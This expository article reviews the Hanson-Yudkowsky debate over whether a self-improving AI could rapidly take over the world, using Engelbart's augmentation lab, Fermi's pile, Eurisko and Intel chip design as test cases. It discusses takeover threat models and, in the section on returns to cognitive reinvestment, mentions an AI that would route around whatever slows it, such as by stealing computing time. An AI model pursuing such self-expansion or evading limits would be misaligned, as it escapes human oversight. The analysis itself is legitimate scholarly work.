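# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" and the dispute with Robin Hanson over self-improving tools

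## Hanson's UberTool parable and the Engelbart example

"Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" is a blog post that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 26 November 2008 to answer an objection from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had asked why anyone should expect a small group of self-improving AIs to take over the world, when a team led by Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, had spent years building tools to improve its own tools and had come nowhere near it. Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools did too little to help invent more tools.

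The post is part of a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky is a research fellow, later published the series as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The debaters use "foom" to mean a very fast rise in one AI's ability, caused by the AI improving itself. Yudkowsky uses it only for growth that is fast relative to whoever is watching.

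Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that few developments in history would match its impact and risk. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the probability that one hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. Yudkowsky credited the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good, but Hanson found earlier descriptions of it vague compared with economists' arguments about growth. He preferred to start from what economists already knew about innovation, so he began with tools.

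### The UberTool company

Hanson's opening post, "Fund UberTool?", appeared on 12 November. He says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. For example, lathes aid drills if engineers use lathes to make better drills. If drills also help to make better lathes, the two form a cycle. Cycles can also be longer, as when A aids B, B aids C, C aids D and D aids A. Hanson thinks such cycles contribute to economic growth in general. When the cycles are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools may improve together especially quickly, which he calls a storm of mutual improvement.

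Storms usually die out. Hanson counts at most three in human history whose effects were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He does not name them in the post, but elsewhere he lists four transitions to a faster mode of growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He presumably means the last three.

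He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan. UberTool Corp has found a set of mutually aiding tools and wants millions to push them through a storm of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and concentrate on tools that make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue until it can burst out and "take over the world", by which Hanson means that its costs would be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries.

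The prize is so large that even a very small probability of success might justify the investment. Hanson asks what it would take to convince the investor of even that small probability. Three storms are a poor record given how many sets of tools have helped to improve others. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the company would have to be doing something on the order of inventing brains or industry, and he thought farming was too low a bar. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan would not act that way.

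### Engelbart's plan

The next day, in "Engelbart as UberTool?", Hanson compared the hypothetical company to Engelbart, the real person he knew of who had come closest to carrying out such a plan. The comparison covers method and conditions but not ambition. Hanson notes that Engelbart never suggested his team, even with more money, might advance far and fast enough to take over the world.

Engelbart (1962) wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* at the Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force. His aim was "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" and to find solutions. He argued that everyone supplements their native ability in such situations with four kinds of aid handed down by their culture: artifacts, or physical objects, among which he now wanted to include computers; language, the concepts and symbols in which a person thinks; methodology, the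 procedures by which a person organizes the work; and training, which makes the other three usable. He treated the human and the aids as one system and named it H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He accepted the term "intelligence amplification" for the result, provided it meant that the whole system would show more intelligence than an unaided human while the human's native intelligence stayed the same.

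Engelbart expected one improvement to set off others because the parts depend on one another. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that could copy passages out of old drafts. A writer with this machine can redraft easily, and so can put thoughts down in any order and sort them later. It then becomes practical to keep and use more elaborate working files, and to adopt procedures that would have been too much trouble before. Engelbart thought that a single device like this could keep a person busy for a long time with the changes it made possible. He compared the long-run gains he hoped for with the gains in personal travel since the days of horseback and sailboat.

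Hanson was interested in the part of the plan that Engelbart came to call bootstrapping, in which a team uses its own tools to build better tools. Engelbart advised going after the quickest gains first and using the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He wanted computer programmers to receive the new aids first, and gave nine reasons. Most are practical, such as the ease of testing whether a program works. The ninth is that the research itself consisted largely of programming, so any success would speed it up. He derived this "regenerative" feature of the plan, as he called it, from the fact that his researchers were developing ways to help people with complex intellectual problems and had such problems themselves.

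Engelbart proposed forming a group of four to six people whose job would be to develop ways of doing that job better. He thought they could start without elaborate measurement. If the tools worked, the group would visibly write and repair programs faster. If no gain was obvious after a year or so, it would be time to use more scientific methods. He thought this first activity "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely".

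Engelbart's plan differs from UberTool's at the next stage. Once the idea had proved successful, he wanted one group to keep improving the researchers' own tools, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while a second group turned the results into systems for outside users. Hanson's imaginary company hoards its improvements until it can dominate, whereas Engelbart meant to give his away as he went. He expected that getting the world to accept them might by then be the hardest problem.

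### The demonstration and the fate of the team

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began funding Engelbart in 1963, and NASA and the Air Force later did too. He used the money to build up a laboratory, the Augmentation Research Center, which did what he had proposed. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, everyone on the team, including project managers and support staff, worked with the tools the team had built. The main product was the oN-Line System (NLS), which let people write, link and rearrange documents on a screen and work on them together. The mouse came out of the group's controlled tests comparing devices for pointing at text.

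Engelbart showed NLS to the public on 9 December 1968, at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. He sat at a console on the stage, and a projector showed his display on a screen 22 feet high, according to DARPA's *on line system*, a page on the history of the project. The computer was 30 miles away in Menlo Park. For 90 minutes he made and sorted lists, followed links between documents, and brought colleagues in Menlo Park onto the screen by video to work with him on the same text. People later called the event "the Mother of All Demos". Hanson, quoting Wikipedia, lists email among the features shown, but that seems a little early. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), a scholarly history of the project, dates the group's work on its mail feature to 1969. Charles Irby, an engineer at another company, was in the audience and was so impressed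 that he talked his way into a job at the laboratory the following week.

In a talk from the mid-1980s, printed after Irby's introduction in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Engelbart recalled that the team had felt sure everyone would then start to augment, but "it didn't happen."

Bardini and Friedewald trace the decline. In 1970 and 1971 several veterans, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center, which later developed personal computing along different lines. Engelbart had meanwhile volunteered to run the information center of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, because he hoped its users would become the next, wider group of people working in NLS. Most of them wanted only a library, and simpler mail programs were available. Engelbart launched compulsory discussion groups inside the laboratory in January 1972. They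 ended that September in open discontent, much of it with his leadership. One staff member reported that outsiders regarded the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke".

Sources disagree about when Engelbart's funding ended. Hanson writes that Engelbart lost most of it in the early 1970s and that his team then dispersed. Bardini and Friedewald write that ARPA ended its support in 1974, while the Doug Engelbart Institute describes twelve continuous years of funding from 1963, which would mean it ended in 1975. In the talk that Irby introduced, Engelbart said that ARPA and Air Force money continued until 1977, but that from 1974 it increasingly paid for other people's goals and his own research "virtually stopped". He remembered a staff of about 18 in 1969 and about 45 in 1976, while Bardini and Friedewald give about 30 by 1969 and the Computer History Museum gives a peak of 50. In 1977 Engelbart's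 employer, SRI, sold the system to Tymshare, a commercial computing firm, and the group dispersed.

Hanson's dates are thus a few years early, and correcting them mostly helps his argument. The team had about a decade to bootstrap, with a growing staff and steady sponsors for most of it, and no runaway improvement appeared. But the laboratory lost some of its best people halfway through, and its staff spent much of 1972 quarreling, so it was not a clean test of what self-improving tools can do.

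### "Thousands of small insights"

Hanson drew the moral on 15 November, in "Friendly Teams". Humans displaced chimpanzees, farmers displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming; each time, he says, a small part of the old world had a head start on a faster way of growing. Engelbart had a head start on computers, the most powerful invention of his century, and knew in detail what to do with them long before others did. If such head starts are enough to take over the world, Engelbart's contemporaries should have worried about how "friendly" he was, Yudkowsky's term for whether a powerful agent has benign aims. They didn't need to, because his team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything", and its tools did not seem to make it radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

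That last remark matters most, since the rest could be bad luck with sponsors. Hanson infers it from how things turned out and offers no measurement. There is some evidence that the group's tools helped to make its next tools. In the account that Irby introduced, Engelbart described how the group moved NLS to a new computer around 1970. Its programmers wrote the new code inside the old NLS and tested it over the network on a machine in Utah. Engelbart said they finished in a remarkably short time, and he gave NLS part of the credit. But a gain on one job doesn't show that the rate of progress kept rising. If the group had been inventing many times faster than its rivals by 1972, its sponsors and fellow researchers would surely have noticed.

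Hanson argues that Engelbart lacked the "thousands of small insights" that a tool needs, beyond a few key ones, to be effective. No small team could have supplied them, because they usually come, a few at a time, from the many people who build and use such tools. Hanson doubts that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had traveled in time and seen a demonstration of modern software, since even with a correct picture of the finished product, most of the small discoveries would still have had to come from many people building and using it.

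A day later, Hanson generalized the point in a list of factors that determine how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the rest. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrower when it depends on many small ones or when competitors can easily learn what the others are doing. He believes that information has become much leakier over history, and that this is why farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life did.

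He gives no evidence about the Engelbart case beyond the thought experiment about time travel. The later history fits his view fairly well, since Bardini and Friedewald describe Xerox, Apple, Microsoft, CERN and Netscape bringing the ideas into mass use through a long process of trial and error. But they blame the laboratory's failure on its internal conflicts and on Engelbart not seeing what users outside it wanted. A team with those problems might have failed whether the missing insights were few or many.

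### The challenge

Hanson closed the third post by noting that some people worry that a small team of AI minds, or even a single one, will find a way to improve itself rapidly and take over the world. "But what makes that scenario reasonable," he asked, "if the UberTool scenario is not?" In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what separated Engelbart from the two earlier takeovers that had succeeded (he did not mean farming or industry). Under the next post, he proposed that part of the reason human brains took over and Engelbart did not was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human tool teams.

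Hanson asks a question and leaves it to the other side to disprove that tool teams are like AIs. His challenge can be restated as the following argument.

1. Of all known human teams, Engelbart's came closest to the UberTool plan, and it had unusually good conditions: a powerful new technology, tight loops of tools improving tools, an early and detailed grasp of what to build, and a skilled staff with years to build it.
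2. The team came nowhere near taking over the world, and its tools did not make it radically productive even at improving its tools.
3. This outcome had a general cause. Effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and a small team cannot produce them by itself.
4. It is therefore unreasonable to expect a small team to take over the world by improving its own tools.
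5. A small team of AIs, or a single AI, that improves itself is like such a team in every respect that matters here.
6. It is therefore unreasonable to expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to take over the world by improving itself.

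## What Yudkowsky means by "recursive"

Yudkowsky's short answer to Hanson is that a computer mouse "isn't recursive enough". He explained what he meant in several posts between 24 November and 5 December, starting with a comparison from nuclear physics.

### The pile and the number k

On 2 December 1942, physicists led by Enrico Fermi started the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and others hit other uranium atoms and split them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, uses the story to introduce k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Adding uranium raises k, and inserting control rods that absorb neutrons lowers it.

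Fermi's team pulled the last rod out in steps, and after each step the radiation rose and then leveled off. At 3:25 p.m. they pulled it out another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept rising. It doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The value of k was 1.0006. If it had been 0.9994, each neutron would have started a chain that averaged about 1,700 neutrons (because 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k)) and then died out. At 1.0006, each generation was slightly larger than the last, and fourteen doublings multiplied the radiation by about 16,000.

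Yudkowsky borrows k for self-improvement, where it means the average number of further improvements that one improvement triggers. He admits the comparison is inexact, because a nuclear pile repeats the same event, while nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and discoveries have no common unit. He still thinks it makes sense to ask about the average when looking at the process very broadly.

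A k below 1 can still produce large gains, since a k of 0.9 multiplies the first gain by ten before the process dies out. When k is above 1, the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been only 0.9946. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that if the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same k can therefore produce a controllable reactor or a disaster. A team that needs a year to turn one tool into the next could have a k slightly above 1 and still not get ahead of anyone for a very long time.

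### The compiler and the mouse

Yudkowsky's first example from computing is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A programmer can write one in the language it compiles and then run it on itself. The result is a faster compiler, but it makes the same changes to programs as before, so compiling it a second time gains nothing further.

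Yudkowsky allows for one exception, a compiler that searches for speedups until it runs out of time. If the first run makes it 20 percent faster, it can do 20 percent more searching in the next run. If extra searching brings a proportional gain in speed, which he calls an unrealistic assumption, the total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent. Each round adds a fifth of what the last round added, so the speed approaches 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + ... = 1.25 times the original. Here k is 0.2, and most of the benefit comes from the first run.

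He thinks Engelbart's tools were much the same. A computer helps with some of the work of improving computers, but people still have to do most of it, and "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice entirely on its own". He says "we would have had a situation on our hands" if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

To explain what is special about the imaginary mouse, he divides the causes behind any solved problem into five levels:

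1. The metacognitive level is the process that builds the mind. For humans this is natural selection.
2. The cognitive level is the mind's own algorithms, which in humans are mostly hidden from the person using them.
3. The metaknowledge level is knowledge about how to find things out, such as the methods of science.
4. The knowledge level is knowledge of the world, such as how much weight steel can support.
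5. The object level is a particular problem, such as building a bridge.

A change near the top of the list affects everything below it. The real mouse helps people with particular tasks, whereas the imaginary one changes the cognitive level. Engelbart's full plan also included new working methods and training, which count as metaknowledge and so rank higher on the list than the mouse, but he expected native human intelligence to stay the same.

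Yudkowsky mainly uses "recursion" to mean that an AI's work on a particular problem can become part of the process that builds its mind. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post of 1 December, he imagines asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other object-level problem, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself and can replace it with the new one.

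### Eurisko

Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had already done something like this. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat applied it to circuit design and to the war game Traveller, in which it designed fleets of spaceships and became champion without having played a human before. It also had heuristics for suggesting new heuristics, and these could modify any heuristic in the system, including themselves. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". According to Lenat, most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write heuristics that could usefully change themselves without always breaking.

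Eurisko's improvements eventually stopped leading to new ones, even though Lenat helped by pruning its heuristics. Yudkowsky considers it "more recursive than either humans or natural selection" in an important sense, but its k was below 1, meaning that each improvement led to fewer than one further improvement on average. He blames a lack of insight, by which he means abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did in physics. Eurisko changed itself either blindly or by simple rules, so it searched the possibilities slowly.

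Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of why Eurisko stalled, which had led him to start Cyc, a project to write down a vast amount of everyday knowledge for computers. Hanson found that theory plausible, and Yudkowsky replied only with the titles of five of his old posts. If Eurisko stalled because it knew too little, a self-improving program may need a huge stock of detailed knowledge, which many people would have to supply. That would fit Hanson's view that tools depend on thousands of small insights. If Eurisko instead lacked a few deep insights, a small team might find them. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gives enough evidence about Eurisko to settle the matter.

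### Why only the mind?

Hanson asked almost at once why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. He said many important innovations let people improve something they previously had to take as given, and each one creates more ways of improving everything else. He later gave the example of transport. Cheaper transport lets people trade over longer distances, which supports a more specialized economy with transport specialists who improve transport further.

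Yudkowsky replied that inventing farming, and using the surplus to feed professional inventors, is different from rewriting one's own source code. He thinks people should accept this distinction before they argue about whether the two will behave alike. That seems right, but it only justifies having a separate word and doesn't show that the new loop is stronger than the old ones. Hanson answered that one can describe anything new either as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, and that the issue is which description is more relevant.

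Yudkowsky's own account of history makes the distinction less useful than he needs it to be. He says that human knowledge has built on itself with a k above 1 while the brain's algorithms stayed roughly constant. In a postscript he was less sure that knowledge had grown exponentially, though he stood by the claim for material production. If his account is right, a process can have a k above 1 without any change to the mind. Eurisko also shows that a program can modify itself at every level it has and still have a k below 1.

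### The bond and the equation

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion*, published on 5 December 2008 to clear up the confusion, describes a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. A friend explains compound interest, so he buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 as well. His total earnings after t years go from 100,000t to 100,500t, which is still a straight line. He then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. This doesn't help much either, because the amount he invests doesn't depend on how much he has earned.

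The test for recursion is whether giving a person $10,000 would raise his earning power. It would if he always invests half of any money he finds. If he invests only 0.1 percent of his earnings, the feedback loop is real but so weak that stronger ones would easily exceed it. If he starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, his money grows by 4 percent a year and doubles about every 17 years. Recursion in Yudkowsky's sense requires a feedback loop that is strong and keeps repeating.

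Yudkowsky describes recursion as a change from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). In the first equation, y depends only on time t, while in the second, y's growth rate depends on y itself. A straight line, y = At, becomes dy/dt = Ay, which is exponential growth. An exponential curve, y = e^t, becomes dy/dt = e^y, whose solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite time C.

He illustrates the second case with Moore's law, which he takes to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months. If chip designers were software running on the chips they design, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling would then take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky knows that physical limits would prevent this and says the scenario isn't realistic, but he uses it to show that engineers who run on computers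 are in a very different position from engineers who use them.

The equation has two weaknesses as a definition. First, it leaves out the strength of the loop. In the bond example, growth depends on the interest rate and the share that the man reinvests, neither of which appears in his original income. Second, it makes growth too easy. Yudkowsky told Hanson that when returns are "sublinear", the rewritten process will be slower than the original, but this is generally false. If y = √t, then y reaches 10 when t is 100. The rewritten equation is dy/dt = √y, and if y starts just above zero, it reaches about 2,500 in the same time. Describing a compiler that stops improving at 25 percent requires a growth rate that falls to zero, which the substitution does not supply.

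### The Intel test

Yudkowsky then applied his test to Intel. He asked how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that the doubling time would change very little and might be 17 or 19 months instead of 18. He concluded that computers did not feed back strongly into making better computers, but asked anyone from Intel to correct him.

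A commenter called Jed, whom Hanson later identified as the chip expert Jed Harris, had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering. Harris said that progress probably rose almost in proportion to computing power. The slowest signal paths in a chip limit its speed, and engineers find them by simulating the physics. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Intel could not simply replace fast processors with a larger number of slow ones, because few people could write software that used many processors well.

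When Yudkowsky asked for a rough figure, Harris estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles run hundreds of times faster, if other constraints stayed the same. He was less sure about the manufacturing process, which limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so he cautiously assumed no effect there. His figure therefore doesn't mean that Moore's law would speed up hundreds of times. Yudkowsky said he'd had no idea that chip designers depended so heavily on physics simulations.

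Harris's answer is the best evidence in the exchange, and it weakens Yudkowsky's example, because it describes tools strongly helping to make better tools without any change to human minds. But it doesn't support the idea that strong loops lead to explosive growth. Harris also said that design cycles had stayed about the same length, because chips had become hundreds of times more complex and the extra complexity used up the extra computing power. Because the work kept getting harder, the strong loop produced only steady growth.

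### Hanson on the definition and the mathematics

In the comments on the post, Hanson asked Yudkowsky to choose between two meanings of "recursive". If it means that growth accelerates, it is an open question whether any particular AI would be recursive. If it means that several factors help one another to grow, it is an open question whether growth accelerates. Yudkowsky rejected both and pointed to the step from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). Hanson replied that this was a yes-or-no definition with no degrees, so it made no sense to say that Engelbart was "not recursive enough".

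Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart lacked a strong and sustained recursion because his inventions didn't speed up his engineering enough to produce further inventions that would speed it up again. He compared this to using talent to buy bonds that paid too little interest to buy many more. Hanson noticed that this was no longer a matter of equations. Yudkowsky then suggested treating recursion as a difference between two versions of a system, and asking whether much more computing power would change Intel's progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson asked where the line between "tremendous" and "fractional" lay, but Yudkowsky didn't reply in that thread.

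Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's account of what happens when a loop does exist. Yudkowsky had argued that a process that folds back on itself should "either flatline or FOOM", because steady growth at a human pace would require exactly the right amount of diminishing returns. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" (4 December), Hanson compared this to a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all predict either very slow or very fast growth. Fast growth would turn a million-dollar investment into billions in profit, so the company concludes that the investment is a great one even if the chance of fast growth is only 0.1 percent. The flaw is that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, no matter how many models predict that they could.

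Three days later, in "Wrapping Up", he added that dozens of factors usually grow together, with several loops in which one speeds up another, yet overall growth is nearly always ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can build a model that grows to infinity by choosing two factors that help each other and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. For that to happen in reality, the loop would have to be much stronger than whatever holds it back.

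Yudkowsky replied to the earlier post that most AIs would stall, but that a few companies do grow as their founders promised. He thought that many limits on human economies, such as bad incentives and regulation, would not apply inside a single mind, and asked why anyone should expect diminishing returns there. Hanson answered that people everywhere take the easiest gains first. Hanson has the stronger mathematical case. Economies have grown almost exponentially for long periods despite many feedback loops, so such growth can't require as lucky a balance as Yudkowsky suggests. Yudkowsky's best response is that human brains barely changed during those periods, so the record is a weak guide to minds that redesign themselves, though this isn't evidence that such minds would grow quickly.

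### The argument without the word

Yudkowsky uses "recursive" in two ways. When he describes the five levels or gives his equation, he means a kind of loop, in which the results of a process change the process. When he says that the mouse isn't recursive enough, he means that its loop is too weak. Eurisko had the right kind of loop but a k below 1, so having that kind of loop doesn't guarantee that it is strong enough. A reader who doesn't notice the shift may think that an AI able to rewrite itself must grow explosively. Yudkowsky doesn't claim this, but his wording encourages it.

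Yudkowsky's reply about Engelbart still works if he drops the word "recursive" and talks only about k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Within Engelbart's team, k was less than one, so the gains died out. This explanation of the failure need not apply to AI, so Yudkowsky can use it to answer Hanson's question of why a small team of AIs should succeed where a team of toolmakers did not.

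Nobody measured k in Engelbart's laboratory, so without a separate reason to believe it, "k was below 1" only restates that no runaway occurred. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the two reasons he gives: tools do little of the thinking that goes into invention, and most of the progress the team relied on came from outside the team. Even if both are true, they don't show that an AI's k would be above 1.

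### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky put the question in more economic terms in his 2013 report, where he took the key issue to be the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is how much more thinking ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it has to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, for whom the issue is whether an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

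He describes three possible outcomes. He says he intends the nuclear pile only as a simple starting point, not as an argument by analogy. If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose work w improves an AI by only log(w). With 1,000 units of work, the improvement is about 6.91 units. If the AI adds those to its original effort, the improvement rises to about 6.915, and after that it hardly changes.

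If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". AIs join a world economy that already grows exponentially and gradually speed up its growth, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. He cites Hanson's prediction that the world economy's doubling time would fall to somewhere between a month and a year.

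The third outcome is an "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. An AI might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky adds that an AI would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, unlike uranium when someone inserts a control rod.

This version puts the line Hanson asked about, between a weak loop and a strong one, at a k of 1. The length of each round is a second number to find. This version also makes the difference between minds and tools an empirical question. Yudkowsky argues that people have never been able to use the profits of their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so an AI that could do the equivalent should grow much faster than people have. But he doesn't calculate k for an AI. He says nobody understands thinking well enough to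 predict the threshold as Fermi did, and proposes that each side write down its assumptions about returns so that others can test them against history.

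## Hidden mental work, and the case where the tool is itself a mind

In the first half of "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky argues that most of the thinking behind an invention happens in parts of the mind that tools don't reach. This is his first reason for putting k below 1 in Engelbart's laboratory. He first reacted to Hanson's example with "What on Earth? With a mouse?", but the opening of Engelbart's 1962 report persuaded him that a plan to make computer users smarter was at least a plausible UberTool.

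### Two mistakes

Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart made two mistakes. The first is "the Classic Mistake of AI", in which people notice the parts of thinking that they can observe and control, such as words, and underestimate how much work their brains do out of sight. People can tell whether they have just said the word "apple", but they can't observe how their visual cortex works out what an apple would look like upside down. Early AI researchers badly underestimated how hard it would be to make computers think, and Yudkowsky believes Engelbart similarly underestimated the difficulty of making them help people think.

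The other mistake was to imagine how someone as intelligent as Engelbart would use a computer. Yudkowsky's example is the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. Forty-three people had a say in it over more than a year, and they produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. He says no software has ever turned an average user into an Engelbart, and that doing so would probably require rewiring the brain.

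This second point doesn't explain much about self-improving tools, because Engelbart's first users were his own skilled, well-trained researchers. It may explain why the public got less out of computers than he hoped, but Hanson had asked why the tools didn't make the research team itself radically productive. The answer to Hanson's question has to come from hidden mental work.

### The typewriter

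Engelbart described a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts, and Yudkowsky agrees that it would be much better than a typewriter. But he supposes that Engelbart overestimated, by a factor of ten, how much of the mental work of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter. The machine can't help with finding good sentences and arguments, so an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent.

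The arithmetic is roughly right. If the typewriter accounts for a sixth of the work and the new machine removes all of it, each page takes five-sixths of the effort and the writer produces 20 percent more. If the typewriter accounts for a sixtieth, the gain is 1.7 percent. A tool that leaves a share h of the work untouched can make someone at most 1/h times as fast. If nine-tenths of inventing is hidden mental work, even perfect tools for the other tenth would speed it up by only 11 percent.

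Yudkowsky supposes the factor of ten without saying where he got it, and nobody had measured how an inventor's effort divides between the visible and hidden parts. If Engelbart was wrong by a factor of two, the gain would be about 10 percent. The example explains how k could have been far below 1, but it isn't evidence that k was that low.

### Hanson's question about the office worker

The day before, Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer gives its user perhaps a 10 percent advantage on various sorts of problems. Hanson asked whether he really thought an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 percent more productive than one with the noncomputer tools of the 1950s. "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" he added.

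Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the 10 percent as a generous estimate of how much a computer enhances intelligence. He agreed that computers help far more with some tasks, such as difficult integrals. But he said the question was about "reinvestable improvement", the part of a gain that goes into making better tools, which then help make still better ones. Office work doesn't qualify. In a post the next day, he said that even a 50 percent rise in office productivity shouldn't impress anyone unless it led to further rises. An optimizing compiler, for example, can make itself 50 percent faster only once.

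This is a good answer to Hanson's first question but not to the second, which was already about reinvestable improvement. Hanson had asked about computer tools as a whole, but Yudkowsky's answer was mostly about the mouse. He doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind without it, and noted that some programmers still swear by Emacs, a text editor that doesn't require one. A commenter pointed out that nobody could place the two billion transistors of the next processor without using current processors, and Jed Harris soon said much the same about chip design at Intel.

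Those examples expose a gap in the argument. Even if most of an inventor's thinking is hidden, inventing also involves calculation, testing and repair, which computers can do on a scale no human could. An engineer whose mind has not improved may still invent faster if each idea takes an hour to test instead of a month. Yudkowsky's argument requires hidden thinking to be the bottleneck, and whether it is will depend on the field.

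### Is this fair to Engelbart?

Yudkowsky admits that he is "reading heavily between the lines of one single paper", and some of his reading contradicts that paper. Engelbart divided human information processing into conscious and unconscious kinds, and said the unconscious kind influences the conscious. He listed intuition and "unconscious dictates" among the things that decide which skill a person uses next. He called whatever organization in the mind produces understanding and judgment "mental structuring", and wrote of it, "We don't know the processes". He thought it might develop like a garden, a basketball team or a machine, and that researchers would have to experiment to learn how to help it develop.

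He also believed that some thought doesn't use symbols. In his account of how human intellect developed, people could handle concepts before they had symbols for them, and symbols later made heavier thinking easier. His example of thought without symbols is a person who lets a door swing shut, suddenly pictures someone behind him carrying hot coffee and sticky pastries, and reaches back to stop the door.

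Yudkowsky's claim about how much Engelbart expected from better tools is better supported. Engelbart wrote that a person's intellectual effectiveness today "has little likelihood of being intelligence limited". He thought that just being able to copy and rearrange text quickly could greatly increase a person's overall effectiveness. He also proposed that people's physical means of handling symbols directly affect how well they can think. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and he wondered how civilization would have developed if nobody had ever had a better pencil.

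The brick is a good argument that bad tools can hold thought back, but tools better than a pencil may not bring gains of the same size, because something else may become the limit once writing is easy. The typewriter example misses part of Engelbart's case. He expected most of the benefit to come from new ways of working that become practical once redrafting is easy, and the example leaves these out because it counts only the effort spent on the typewriter. Engelbart knew about hidden mental work and bet that better tools and methods would let people get much more out of it. Yudkowsky bets that they won't, and he could be right even if Engelbart didn't make the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

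### A tool that is itself a mind

Yudkowsky makes one exception, and his whole reply to Hanson depends on it. If the UberTool "was itself a mind", and if its self-improvement could take over more and more of the intellectual labor done by the outside world, "then it would be a different story".

The weaker claim is that Engelbart's failure is poor evidence about such a tool. If he failed because his tools couldn't do the hidden part of inventing, he would have failed whether or not a self-improving AI, which does that part itself, can succeed. This is a sound reply to Hanson, whose argument works only if a small team of AIs resembles a team of toolmakers in every respect that matters.

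The argument depends on why Engelbart failed. If he failed because useful tools need thousands of small insights from the people who build and use them, an AI would need those insights too. It might produce many of them itself, but some come only from using a tool and seeing what goes wrong. Bardini and Friedewald's account of quarrels and departures at Engelbart's lab suggests a third explanation. If that explanation is right, the case has little bearing on either tools or AIs.

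The stronger claim is that a tool with a mind would have a k above 1. Yudkowsky doesn't argue for this in the post, since his condition already assumes that the AI keeps improving itself. Eurisko could rewrite its own heuristics and still ran out of improvements. A tool that can do the hidden work can help more than one that can't. If nine-tenths of inventing is hidden, an AI that did half of the hidden part, along with everything ordinary tools can do, could make inventors up to 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.1. An AI that did all of the thinking would remove that limit, but research also takes experiments and computing time, which could become the next limit. Each improvement might also be harder to find than the last.

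In 2008 nobody could test either claim on a working system. AI models now do some of the thinking in programming and in AI research, so there is some evidence about both.

### AI and programmers

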